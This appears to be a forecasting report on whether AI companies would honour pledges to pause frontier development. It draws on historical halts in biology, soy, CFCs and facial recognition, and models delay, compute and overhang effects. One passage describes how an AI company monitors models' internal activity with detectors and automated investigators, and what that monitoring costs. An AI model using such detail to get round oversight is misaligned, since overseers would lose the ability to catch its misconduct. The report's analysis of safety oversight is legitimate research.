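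The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. This is close to the safeguard rule, except that the deferral could also end if the danger turned out to be small. Berg and his ten co-signatories admitted that the deferral would delay some worthwhile experiments and perhaps end others.

Some scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", and Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, agrees. Nobody inspected laboratories, so "universally" means that no violations are known. Universal compliance is still plausible because the field was small, its most eminent members had signed, and violators would have had trouble publishing their results.

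The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health made a condition of funding. James Watson had signed Berg's letter but changed his mind and voted against the organisers' document. The rules have since loosened, and Grace found few constraints left by 2015. Nobody has measured whether the halt prevented any harm.

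A little money was already involved. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who both signed the letter, applied for a patent on the technique the same year, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Companies such as Merck and General Electric sent scientists to Asilomar, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. But no company had a product on the market that it could lose to a halt.

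The second pause concerned H5N1, a bird flu that often kills the people it infects but rarely passes between them. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make the virus more transmissible in mammals. Other H5N1 research continued, including work on vaccines.

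The 60-day pause lasted a year because governments and funders took that long to agree on rules. Both teams published their full results during the pause, so it delayed new experiments but didn't stop their existing findings from spreading. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled their rules. US-funded scientists had to wait until February for the US government's new framework. Again there were no inspections, and compliance depended on there being few suitable laboratories and on their need for public grants.

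The US government imposed a longer halt in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories. It stopped funding a wider class of experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS until December 2017. The accidents led to a broader halt than the debate about possible dangers had, as also happened at OpenAI in 2026. The 2012 pause lasted six times as long as its organisers had announced. A forecaster who enters an announced length for an AI halt should allow for an overrun, particularly if the company needs someone else's decision to resume.

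### Soy and the Amazon

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking the traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM to the destruction of the Amazon rainforest. By July, two trade associations whose members bought 90% of the region's soy had promised not to buy any grown on newly cleared land. They made the promise for two years, kept renewing it, and in 2016 extended it indefinitely. It originally applied to land cleared after July 2006, but the cut-off was later moved to July 2008.

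The traders were therefore applying a condition to each farm, and they could check it unusually well. A working group of traders, campaigners and officials compared maps of soy fields with the government's satellite record of deforestation. It then used a land registry to identify the owners and gave the traders a yearly list of farms to avoid.

Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015), in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, found that nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the agreement, compared with only about 1% by 2014. In Mato Grosso, the main soy state, at least 627 soy properties had cleared forest illegally, while traders had excluded only 115 for breaking the moratorium. Gibbs and colleagues infer that farmers were more likely to obey the traders than the law. They acknowledge that part of the gap exists because the moratorium covered only the fields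 where soy grew, while the law covered the whole farm.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the moratorium from the government's crackdown on deforestation, which was under way at the same time. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, dealt with this by using the moratorium's limits. It applied in the Amazon but not in the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna, and it should have affected only land suitable for soy. They followed about 280,000 forested points from 2002 to 2016 and estimated

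effect = (ΔS,A − ΔN,A) − (ΔS,C − ΔN,C),

where Δ is the change in the yearly deforestation rate after 2006, S and N stand for land that is and isn't suitable for soy, and A and C for the Amazon and the Cerrado. Economists call this a triple-differences design.

In the Amazon, deforestation fell by 0.98 percentage points a year more on suitable land than on unsuitable land. The moratorium did not cause all of that difference, because suitable land also did better in the Cerrado, by 0.42 points. Subtracting the Cerrado figure leaves 0.56 points. The full regression, which adds economic and geographical controls, gives 0.66, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.98. That amounts to 35% less deforestation on the affected land, or 18,000 square kilometres of forest saved in ten years, give or take 9,000.

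The soy moratorium accounts for about a quarter of the fall in deforestation on Amazon land suitable for soy. Dan Nepstad, who led an earlier study, put its share at 5 to 10% in an interview for Mongabay's *Amazon soy moratorium* (2017). His figure seems to refer to the whole decline, including places where nobody would have planted soy, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

The result most relevant to AI is that the same promise from the same traders worked only where somebody could tell which farms had broken the rule. Where the working group monitored and farmers had registered their land, deforestation fell by 1.53 points. Where neither was true, it fell by 0.16 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Registration without the traders' threat also had no detectable effect.

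Some of the clearing may have moved elsewhere. *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) estimates, using a model of world trade, that the moratorium prevented 409,000 hectares of clearing from 2011 to 2016, but that 53% of this was displaced to other parts of Brazil. Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant displacement nearby, though they couldn't rule it out further away. Traders also bought some soy through intermediaries. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* reports that in 2018 farmers planted 882 square kilometres of soy on land cleared after the cut-off.

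Companies can keep their pledges without having any effect. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* (2026) found that palm oil companies mostly kept similar pledges but that deforestation was no lower as a result. A forecaster who scored those pledges would set p close to 1 but would be wrong to expect a delay.

### How the soy moratorium ended

For most of its existence, the moratorium was easy to comply with. The region had 9.7 to 15 million hectares of suitable land that farmers had cleared before 2008, and soy planting more than tripled without much new clearing. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the area it covered. WWF, which belonged to the working group along with Greenpeace, funded that research, so the findings come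 from one side of the dispute. Farmers' groups had long objected that the traders were banning clearing that Brazilian law allows.

From 1 January 2026, a new Mato Grosso law took state tax breaks away from companies that followed environmental agreements stricter than national law. State auditors found breaks worth about 4.7 billion reais from 2019 to 2024, or under 0.8 billion a year (The Star, *Soy trading firms to exit Amazon protection pact*, 2025). The head of the state's soy growers gave a much higher figure of 4 billion a year (Associated Press, *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*). Losing even the lower amount was enough to make traders leave. Within the first week of January, their main association told the state that it and many of its members were withdrawing (The Cattle Site, *Brazil soy traders move to exit Amazon deforestation pact*, 2026).

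The competition regulator had meanwhile opened a cartel case against two associations and 30 traders. In August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that both the moratorium and the state laws against it were constitutional (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*). The regulator then closed its case (MLex, 2026, *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling*). The traders were now allowed to take part in the moratorium, but they had already left it, and their association doesn't expect to revive it. AI companies now facing an antitrust suit over "pacing" could likewise be cleared too late for the ruling to matter. Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the moratorium to cause another 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, give or take 0.67 million.

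The moratorium had lasted nineteen and a half years. A forecaster using only that record would have estimated about a 5% chance of collapse in the coming year, but one who had also read the Mato Grosso law could have predicted the month it would collapse.

### Facial recognition for police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three technology companies halted sales of facial recognition within four days. IBM went first and said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year, to give Congress time to pass rules. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

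Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia kept selling facial recognition, so police could still buy it. The three companies that halted gave up very little. One of Amazon's few known police customers, a sheriff's office in Oregon, had reportedly been paying about $7 a month. The companies' small loss probably explains why the halt spread so fast, unlike OpenAI's far more expensive pauses in 2026.

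Outsiders could check the halts only through contracts and leaks, and most later disputes were about scope. In 2023 IBM won a contract for a British government biometrics system that included face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 decision, which had covered only "general purpose" products. Amazon had extended its halt indefinitely by 2024, when the US Justice Department listed an FBI project that used Rekognition to analyse images and video. People then argued about what the halt had covered. Five years after the announcements, Congress still hadn't passed a national law, so Microsoft's condition for resuming remained unmet. Nobody seems to have measured whether police used facial recognition any less.

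### The five cases side by side

| Case | Condition | Who joined, who didn't | Cost of stopping | Checks | How long | What ended it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, CFCs | Credible evidence of harm | DuPont alone; European rivals kept selling | High in 1975, lower by 1988 | Public production data; DuPont judged the science | Nearly 13 years from promise to exit | Permanent, later required by law | None attributable to the promise |
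| Recombinant DNA | Until scientists had assessed hazards or found safeguards | Apparently every laboratory | Delayed research | None formal | 7 months | Safety guidelines | None |
| H5N1 flu | Time for public debate and rules | 39 researchers, including both leading teams | Delayed research | None formal; funders had leverage | 60 days planned, a year in practice | New rules from governments and funders | None |
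| Amazon soy | Land cleared after the cut-off | Buyers of 90% of the crop | Low until 2026 | Satellites, land registry, yearly list | 19.5 years | Loss of tax breaks | 35% less deforestation on suitable land |
| Facial recognition | Until Congress acted (Amazon, Microsoft); none (IBM) | Three large companies; specialists stayed out | Tiny | None | Over five years | Largely still in force, with disputes over scope | None |

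### Why the cases give no base rate

The five halts are in the table because they eventually happened, so counting the four that began as halts as kept promises would make p look higher than the evidence justifies.

DuPont is the only remaining case, and its promise can be counted as either kept or broken. If a forecaster adds it, with equal weight, to the earlier estimate from OpenAI's Astra case, the 90% interval for p is 37 to 98% if both promises count as kept and 2 to 63% if both count as broken. Splitting the soy moratorium into thousands of decisions about individual farms would make the interval far narrower, but those decisions were not independent. They all relied on the same tax breaks and satellites, and most of the traders left the moratorium together in January 2026.

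People also remember halts much better than they remember promises that came to nothing. DuPont's advertisement would be forgotten if the ozone theory had turned out to be wrong. Suppose 100 companies promise to stop selling a product if it proves dangerous, and it does. Twenty stop and 80 quietly keep selling it. If journalists or historians write up 15 of the 20 but only four of the 80, anyone reading the record will find that 15 of 19 companies, or 79%, kept their word, when only 20% actually did.

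The cases aren't independent, either. In 2012 the US government's biosecurity advisers compared the argument over H5N1 to Asilomar, so the second biology pause partly imitated the first.

A usable base rate requires a list of promises recorded when companies made them, before anyone knew the outcome. A researcher could collect every conditional promise in, say, ten years of annual reports and check what happened to each. The scoring of AI companies' White House commitments worked this way, but most of those promises required little sacrifice. Until someone does the same for promises that require more, the historical cases are more useful for deciding which variables belong in the model than for setting their values.

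### What is different about AI

Speed is probably the most important difference. DuPont took almost thirteen years to decide that its condition had been met. If an AI's time horizon doubles every four months, thirteen years is 39 doublings, and Larkfield goes from one hour to its milestone in six. Even the seven-month debate over recombinant DNA would cover nearly two doublings. Arguments about evidence only delayed action in the other cases, but they could use up all the time an AI halt was meant to provide.

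AI companies also have much more to lose commercially from a halt. Amazon and Microsoft gave up a small share of their sales. The soy traders could still buy from land cleared long ago, and DuPont could expect to earn more from a substitute. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell frontier models and have no substitute for them. A halted AI company can keep selling its existing models, which helps for a few months, but customers would eventually switch to a rival's newer model.

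The number of competitors seems to matter less. Fewer than half a dozen large producers dominated the CFC market, and there are about as many frontier AI companies. But an AI company that falls behind during a halt may find it harder to recover than a soy trader would, because a rival that keeps training gets a model that can help build the next one. A soy trader that buys from a forbidden farm gets one cheap harvest, which doesn't make it any better at trading soy the next year.

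For these reasons, p should probably be lower in AI than the historical cases might suggest, at least for halts of several months. The biology pauses are a better guide to short halts, where a company loses some research time but not its market.

DuPont's experience points to one way p could rise. Maxwell and Briscoe write of "coalitions of the green and the greedy", meaning environmentalists allied with companies that expect to profit from regulation. An AI company that had finished its safeguards before its rivals would lose little from a compulsory halt and might gain a lead. Its calls for regulation would deserve more weight in a forecast than the same calls from a company that wasn't ready.

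## How much would a halt delay the frontier?

A four-month halt might delay the first arrival by four months, by three weeks or not at all. The delay depends mostly on how close the nearest rival is and on what happens to the halted company's chips and ideas during the halt.

### If only the leader stops

Let the leader reach the milestone at time T and its nearest rival at T + G, where G is the follower gap. If the leader halts for L months and never makes up the lost time, it arrives at T + L. The first arrival is then the earlier of T + L and T + G, so the halt delays it by

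min(L, G).

If the rival is two months behind, halts of two months, four months and a year all delay the date when the first company reaches the milestone by two months. The longer halts only change which company reaches it first. The delay depends on the gap at the milestone, which may differ from today's. A rival with fewer chips could be two months behind now and four months behind a year later.

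If the nearest rival halts as well, the delay is at most the gap between the leader and the closest developer that carries on. For example, suppose the leader has rivals two and five months behind it. If only the leader halts for eight months, the first arrival is delayed by two months. If the nearer rival also halts for eight months, the delay is five months.

A halt delays the first arrival only if the halting company would otherwise have arrived first, and nobody can be sure which company that will be. If the company has a 40% chance of being first, and would be two months ahead of the next company in that case, a halt of at least two months delays the first arrival by 0.8 months on average.

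Uncertainty about the gap lowers the average delay further. If the gap is fixed at four months, a four-month halt delays the frontier by four months. If the gap is equally likely to be zero or eight months, its average is still four, but the same halt causes no delay half the time, so the average delay is two months. A simulation should therefore draw a new gap for each run.

One company's halt might also lead others to halt. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Geoffrey Irving, who thinks AI development has become so dangerous that a company should stop even alone. Irving also thinks each company that stops makes it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz doesn't think things have reached that point, though within two weeks he had become much less confident of this. No rival is known to have stopped because OpenAI did in 2026, so a forecaster should give such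 imitation a low probability.

### Followers who copy the leader

The limit assumes that the rival keeps its pace after the leader stops. The rival may not be able to if it relies on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead over China at four to eight months. Its August update cites a gap of about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

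If China needs twelve months to make what is normally four to eight months of progress, it is moving at between a third and two thirds of its usual pace. Suppose China is six months behind and moves at half its usual pace, and every American company halts when the milestone is a year away. China catches up with the halted companies after 12 months. It then needs another 24 months to make the remaining year's worth of progress, so it reaches the milestone in month 36. Without the halt, an American company would have reached it in month 12, so a six-month gap allows a two-year delay.

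In general, if the follower keeps a share φ of its pace and the leader was d months from the milestone, the delay is at most

(G + d)/φ − d.

When φ is 1, this is just G.

The AI Futures Project still expects an American slowdown to delay the frontier by "at most a year or so". It assumes the United States would speed up again rather than let China take the lead. In the example, the United States would restart in month 12 and reach the milestone in month 24, a year late.

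The evidence for φ is thin. The essay *America First* also argues that the United States might be able to slow the whole world by slowing itself, but its evidence is mostly social media posts, and it describes the argument as speculation. It suggests measuring how much of each foreign model derives from public American ones, which would greatly help forecasters. It also points out that American companies now use several techniques that Chinese companies pioneered. Chinese developers with nothing left to copy might put more money into their own research, so φ could rise again during a long halt.

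Copying matters much less when only one American company halts. Chinese developers can distil the next-best American model instead, and the halted company's closest rivals are other American companies with large research programmes of their own. For one company's promise, the few months by which followers trail the leader are still the better limit on the delay.

If a company halts only its releases, rivals' reliance on copying can widen the company's lead. Its researchers keep working with the new model while rivals have nothing new to distil, and the first arrival isn't delayed.

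If an agreement includes every serious developer, the delay is no longer limited by how soon followers catch up. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast, so it shows how long such a deal might last if it worked.

### When compute sets the pace

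So far the leader has lost exactly as much time as it spent halted. To see whether it would, a forecaster needs a model of how compute becomes progress. The one by Whitfill and colleagues is the simplest, because it treats compute as the only limit on research. In it, the time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the algorithmic multiplier, A. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

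growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A).

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as the compute that researchers spend on experiments. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute, R, then

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R.

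This is why halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454, so multiplying training compute by ten makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, if research compute quadruples every year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months. METR measured a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The match is encouraging but only a rough check, because the 0.95 comes from a version of the model that includes human researchers.

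Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models supports a constant ε, apart from the flattening at the top. The flattening may have occurred because Meta trained all three Llama models on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size varied. With a correction for this, a single slope explains 95% of the variation, up from 91%. The test has only 30 data points, and they don't consider it decisive.

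Their forecast, in which OpenAI's compute growth slows from about 2028, puts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen in the slow years. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. AI has improved faster since 2025 than this forecast assumed, so its dates now look too late, but the reason for the delay still holds if compute limits research.

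The proportional rule is a big assumption, and evidence from Barnett (2025) suggests that it overstates the delay from a modest cut in compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, he catalogued 36 improvements in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute went into developing each one. Among those that took a significant amount, the requirement doubled every year. If a company's supply of compute quadruples every year while its most demanding experiments need only twice as much, it can lose some of that supply and still run them. Barnett doubts how much caps on compute alone could achieve. However, his evidence covers only pretraining, and much recent progress has come from later stages.

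### Lost months, lost compute and lost growth

Whitfill and colleagues estimate delays of several years from compute growth that stays slower for years, so their estimates can't be applied to a four-month halt. A halt temporarily interrupts the use of compute. A lasting cut in the level of compute leaves a company with, say, 20% less than it would have had, but its supply keeps growing at the old rate. A cut in the growth rate makes the shortfall larger every year.

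If a company permanently loses a fraction f of its compute, and its supply would otherwise multiply by k every year, it falls behind by

ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(k) years.

For a 20% cut and fourfold growth, that is ln(1.25)/ln(4), or 0.16 years, about two months. The company stays about two months behind its old schedule whether the milestone is one year away or ten. The table compares the three cases, assuming the company never recovers any of the time it spent halted.

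| Time to the milestone at fourfold growth | Delay from a four-month halt | Delay from 20% less compute | Delay if compute grows threefold a year | Delay if compute grows twofold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 months | 2 months | 3 months | 1 year |
| 3 years | 4 months | 2 months | 9 months | 3 years |
| 5 years | 4 months | 2 months | 16 months | 5 years |

Monitoring mostly reduces the level of compute available for other work. In August 2026, OpenAI described a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute. It estimated that monitoring requires extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (used to run a model rather than train it) being monitored, with large differences between workloads.

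Two months is an upper limit, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all of its compute this way. If monitored inference made up half the total, the delay would be under a month. The monitored share has been rising, though. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the system now covers much more than the highest-risk runs. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tightening the security of its research systems. Much of that was engineers' time, which the 20% figure doesn't include.

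In a forecast of about a year, a forecaster can treat monitoring as a slightly slower pace of progress, but over five years this would overstate its effect. Monitoring keeps slowing growth only if it takes an ever larger share of compute. If it took another fifth of the remaining compute every year, fourfold annual growth would fall to 3.2-fold, and progress would be 16% slower for as long as that continued.

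Compute growth may also slow without any halt. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will wait for returns on one round of spending before funding the next, and that bigger projects will take longer to build. The simulation should include this slowdown both with and without halts. If only the run with halts includes it, the forecast will wrongly attribute the resulting delay to the promise. Slower growth also lengthens the delay from any given loss of compute. If compute doubles each year, losing 20% of it causes a delay of four months instead of two.

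### When AI does the research

Adding human researchers to Whitfill and colleagues' model changes little. By their rough calculation, halving the growth of compute would then slow the growth of the horizon by 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers matters more, because a company that falls behind also has weaker AI to help it with the next step. The AI Futures Project's model includes this feedback. Since August it has also simulated the leading company's training run, because a better algorithm improves AI only once a company trains a model with it. This change lowered the model's probability of very fast progress after the Automated Coder.

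The group used the model to test its rule reserving 95% of compute for outside customers and published safety research. Because some of the safety work would also help capabilities, the rule leaves the equivalent of 10% of compute for improving them. A company that had been spending half its compute on capabilities would be left with a fifth as much. By the formula for a lasting cut, the company would fall about 14 months behind. That figure leaves out the feedback, which would add to the delay.

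In the simulations, most of the delay comes while AI capabilities are still relatively low. This makes sense if the rule slows every stage by a similar factor. For example, if an early stage would have taken twelve months and a late stage two months, tripling both adds 24 months to the early stage and four to the late one. The AI Futures Project considers this a drawback because it thinks extra time is most useful near the end, when the risks are greatest and AI can do more of the safety research.

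A second rule would allow companies to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In the simulations, progress under this rule is faster than under the rule on compute at low levels of capability and slower at high levels.

Kokotajlo's estimates of coding uplift help explain why. In August 2026, when he put the uplift at 2, a company limited to nine-month-old models would have had an uplift of about 1.3, because the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months. Its programmers would have worked at about two thirds of their normal speed. At the Automated Coder milestone, where he puts the uplift at 20, the older model would give only 6.5, about a third of the speed. Coding is only part of research, so the effect on overall progress would be smaller in both cases. The rule would also cause little delay if AI turns out to speed up research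 only slowly. The AI Futures Project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself quickly.

The compute rule in these simulations begins when companies reach the Automated Coder, so it doesn't delay that milestone. If it began earlier, it would delay the Automated Coder but add less time afterwards. For someone forecasting the Automated Coder, a rule's start date can therefore matter more than its percentages.

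Both rules are proposals for governments, but a company's promise or the if-then pacing that the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes could take the same form. A partial halt of this kind is closer to a lasting cut in compute than to a stop, and the forecaster should model it that way.

### What a halted company gets back

During a halt, new chips keep arriving and researchers keep having ideas. Researchers may also prepare training data. The accumulated chips, ideas and data are called an overhang, and a company that can use them all when it restarts may progress faster than it did before the halt.

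Whitfill and colleagues' equations imply that a company would recover very strongly from a halt. If λ is 1, a company's algorithms depend only on the total experimental compute it has ever used. If that total grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so the compute missed during a four-month halt soon becomes small by comparison.

If the total is 100 when the halt begins, a company that doesn't halt reaches 159 after four months and 400 after a year. A company that halts for the first four months misses the 59 units of growth from that period, so it has 341 after a year and its algorithms are about 1.4 months behind. Its training compute is back to normal by then because the new chips arrived on schedule. Algorithms account for only about half of the growth in effective compute, so the company is about three weeks behind overall.

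Three weeks is almost certainly too short. Whitfill and colleagues point out that their theory assumes changes happen instantly, whereas a real company needs time to turn compute into better algorithms and trained models. Many experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones, so doubling the number of chips won't halve the time a series of experiments takes.

Gan's model gives a delay of about five months for a year-long pause during which compute keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project that implies a similar delay. According to that estimate, ten times the compute would make an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster, about five times as fast. If compute grew fourfold during a one-year halt just before the explosion, the explosion would be 2.6 times as fast. An explosion that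 would have taken twelve months would start a year late but take only 4.6 months, so it would end 4.6 months late. Both calculations rely on the AI Futures Project's judgments, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

Forethought is mainly worried about much longer halts. Under Plan A, the total stock of compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while software progress is on hold. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the deal, and a year's progress would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, a year's progress would take less than a day. Companies would also know about algorithms the deal had banned, and a company that broke the deal could use them almost immediately. By comparison, a four-month halt at one company leaves it with about 59% more chips than it had at the start.

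Forethought leans towards limiting chips first, because it is easier to build more of them later than to destroy them. But *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that shrinking one overhang enlarges others. The model assumes that rapid self-improvement starts at a fixed level of capability. Developers with fewer chips need better algorithms to reach that level, and can still speed up afterwards by adding chips. The model also finds that unused improvements in software efficiency have the largest effect on the speed afterwards, because there are many of them and AI can use them up quickly.

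The rebound may be weaker, for two reasons. Companies buy chips because customers and investors pay for better AI. Chips already on order will keep arriving for some months, but if a halt lasts much longer, investors may stop funding new orders. Also, if a company has moved chips to serving paying customers, it would have to turn those customers away to use the chips for training again.

No AI halt has lasted long enough to test this. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks, and the normal scatter in measured capabilities would hide any catching up. For a halt of several months at one company, it seems reasonable to assume that 40 to 100% of the halt's length becomes a lasting delay. The low end fits a company that keeps receiving chips and running small experiments, and the high end fits one whose chip deliveries also stop.

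This range matters less if a rival is close behind. A four-month halt would make the leader 1.6 to four months late, but if a rival two months behind carries on, the first arrival would be only 1.6 to two months late. An error in the follower gap would therefore probably affect the forecast more than an error in the overhang.

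## How do climate forecasters count pledges that may not be kept?

Climate forecasters have included doubtful promises in their models for years. Most of them calculate future warming several times, each time assuming that governments keep more of their promises to cut emissions, and publish all the results side by side. They don't try to guess whether governments will keep those promises.

### One result for each level of trust

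The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes several scenarios each year in its World Energy Outlook. In the 2025 edition, the Current Policies Scenario counts only laws and regulations already in force. It leads to about 2.9°C of warming by 2100, according to Climate Adaptation Platform's *World Energy Outlook 2025 Tackles Energy Demands and Fixes*. The Stated Policies Scenario also counts policies that governments say they intend to adopt, if the IEA thinks they probably will. It leads to 2.5°C of warming, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA*. Four of the five scenarios in the 2026 edition show only incremental cuts in fossil fuel demand, Beer (2026) reports in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*.

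The IEA has also published an Announced Pledges Scenario, which assumed that governments would meet their commitments under the 2015 Paris Agreement. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, notes that the 2025 World Energy Outlook didn't focus on this scenario and calls the resulting forecasts unrealistic, including a peak in oil demand before 2030. The usual reply is that the scenarios aren't forecasts, as IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* points out. This is fair, since a scenario that assumes governments keep their pledges isn't wrong just because they break them. But someone planning a refinery needs a forecast, and will probably use whichever scenario looks most likely.

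The IEA's test for stated policies is yes-or-no, which can mislead when many policies are uncertain. Suppose ten governments each plan a policy that would cut emissions by one unit, and each policy has a 60% chance of happening. A forecaster who counts every policy that is more likely than not will count a cut of ten units, although the expected cut is six. At 40%, the same forecaster would count nothing, although the expected cut is four. A forecaster makes the same error by deciding that a company "will probably halt" and then setting the compliance probability, p, to 1.

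The UN Environment Programme's yearly Emissions Gap Report separates unconditional national pledges, which countries promise to carry out by their own means, from conditional ones, which depend on outside support such as finance from richer countries. (An AI company's if-then promise is conditional on a danger rather than on someone else's help.) The 2025 report projected warming of 2.5°C if countries kept only their unconditional pledges and 2.3°C if they kept both kinds.

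The projections in the 2026 report are worse. Warming reaches 2.6°C even if countries deliver their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). If they also meet their net-zero targets, the dates by which they promise to remove as much greenhouse gas as they emit, warming reaches 2.1°C. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributes to the report, says this most optimistic figure rose mainly because the United States rolled back its policies.

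Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) also separates binding long-term targets from those that governments have only announced.

| What the forecaster trusts | IEA, 2025 | UN, 2025 | UN, 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies in force | 2.9°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Intended policies judged likely | 2.5°C | – | – | – |
| Unconditional pledges only | – | 2.5°C | – | – |
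| National pledges in full | – | 2.3°C | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Binding long-term targets as well | – | – | – | 2.1°C |
| All net-zero targets as well | – | 1.9°C | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

The columns aren't strictly comparable. Jendrischik (2026) explains in *Emissions Gap Report 2026* that the UN's 2.8°C is the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, and that there is a 10% chance of more than 3.4°C. Other groups may report a different point in the range. AI forecasters who publish dates for several levels of trust should say whether each date is a median and give the range around it.

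### Rating the pledges

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Rogelj and colleagues rated countries' net-zero pledges by legal force, published plans and current emissions, then calculated warming under different degrees of trust in the pledges. These criteria make sense because repealing a law takes more effort than dropping a promise made in a speech, a published plan suggests that officials have worked out how to reach the target, and current emissions show whether the country has started cutting.

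Such ratings can change a projection considerably. In Climate Action Tracker's figures, trusting every promise instead of none lowers projected warming by 0.8°C, from 2.7°C to 1.9°C. Binding long-term targets account for 0.5°C of that, and the pledges for 2030 and 2035 for only 0.1°C. Most of the reduction therefore depends on future governments keeping promises made by today's. Climate Action Tracker warns that without credible policies the targets may turn out to be "empty promises".

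The projection also sensibly ignores any target that would allow more emissions than the country's existing policies are expected to produce. For example, a country heading for 90 units of emissions could keep a promise to stay under 100 without changing its policies. According to Rogelj, the countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than current trends. Ranking countries by how well they keep their pledges would therefore put some of the least ambitious at the top.

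### How trust has worked out

The 1.5°C pathways that researchers built between 2015 and 2020 described what the world needed to do and weren't meant as predictions. They assumed that emissions would start falling in about 2020. Emissions kept rising, and Jendrischik reports that they are now almost 80% above the level the pathways required by 2030. The pathways would have been badly wrong as forecasts, and they are no longer useful as a guide to what could still happen. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) now mostly leaves out 1.5°C scenarios, because none of the outlooks published in 2025 contains a plausible path to that target.

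Forecasts that left out pledges also did poorly. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, projected warming was just under 4°C under existing policies and between 3 and 3.5°C under the pledges, according to IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large*. By 2025, the projection under existing policies had fallen to just under 3°C. A forecaster who believed the pledges in 2015 was closer to this later projection than one who counted only policies in force, though both were too pessimistic. However, the UN's methods changed over those ten years, and this compares one projection with another, not with actual temperatures.

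Meeting an emissions target does not show that a government acted on its pledge. The UN summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but also says that solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA* that a crisis in oil and gas supplies further boosted electrification in 2026. A country may meet its target because petrol became expensive, and a forecaster who credits the pledge will trust the next pledge too much.

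The last few years give less reason to trust pledges. Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under current policies was 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024 and is now 2.7°C, despite a new round of pledges.

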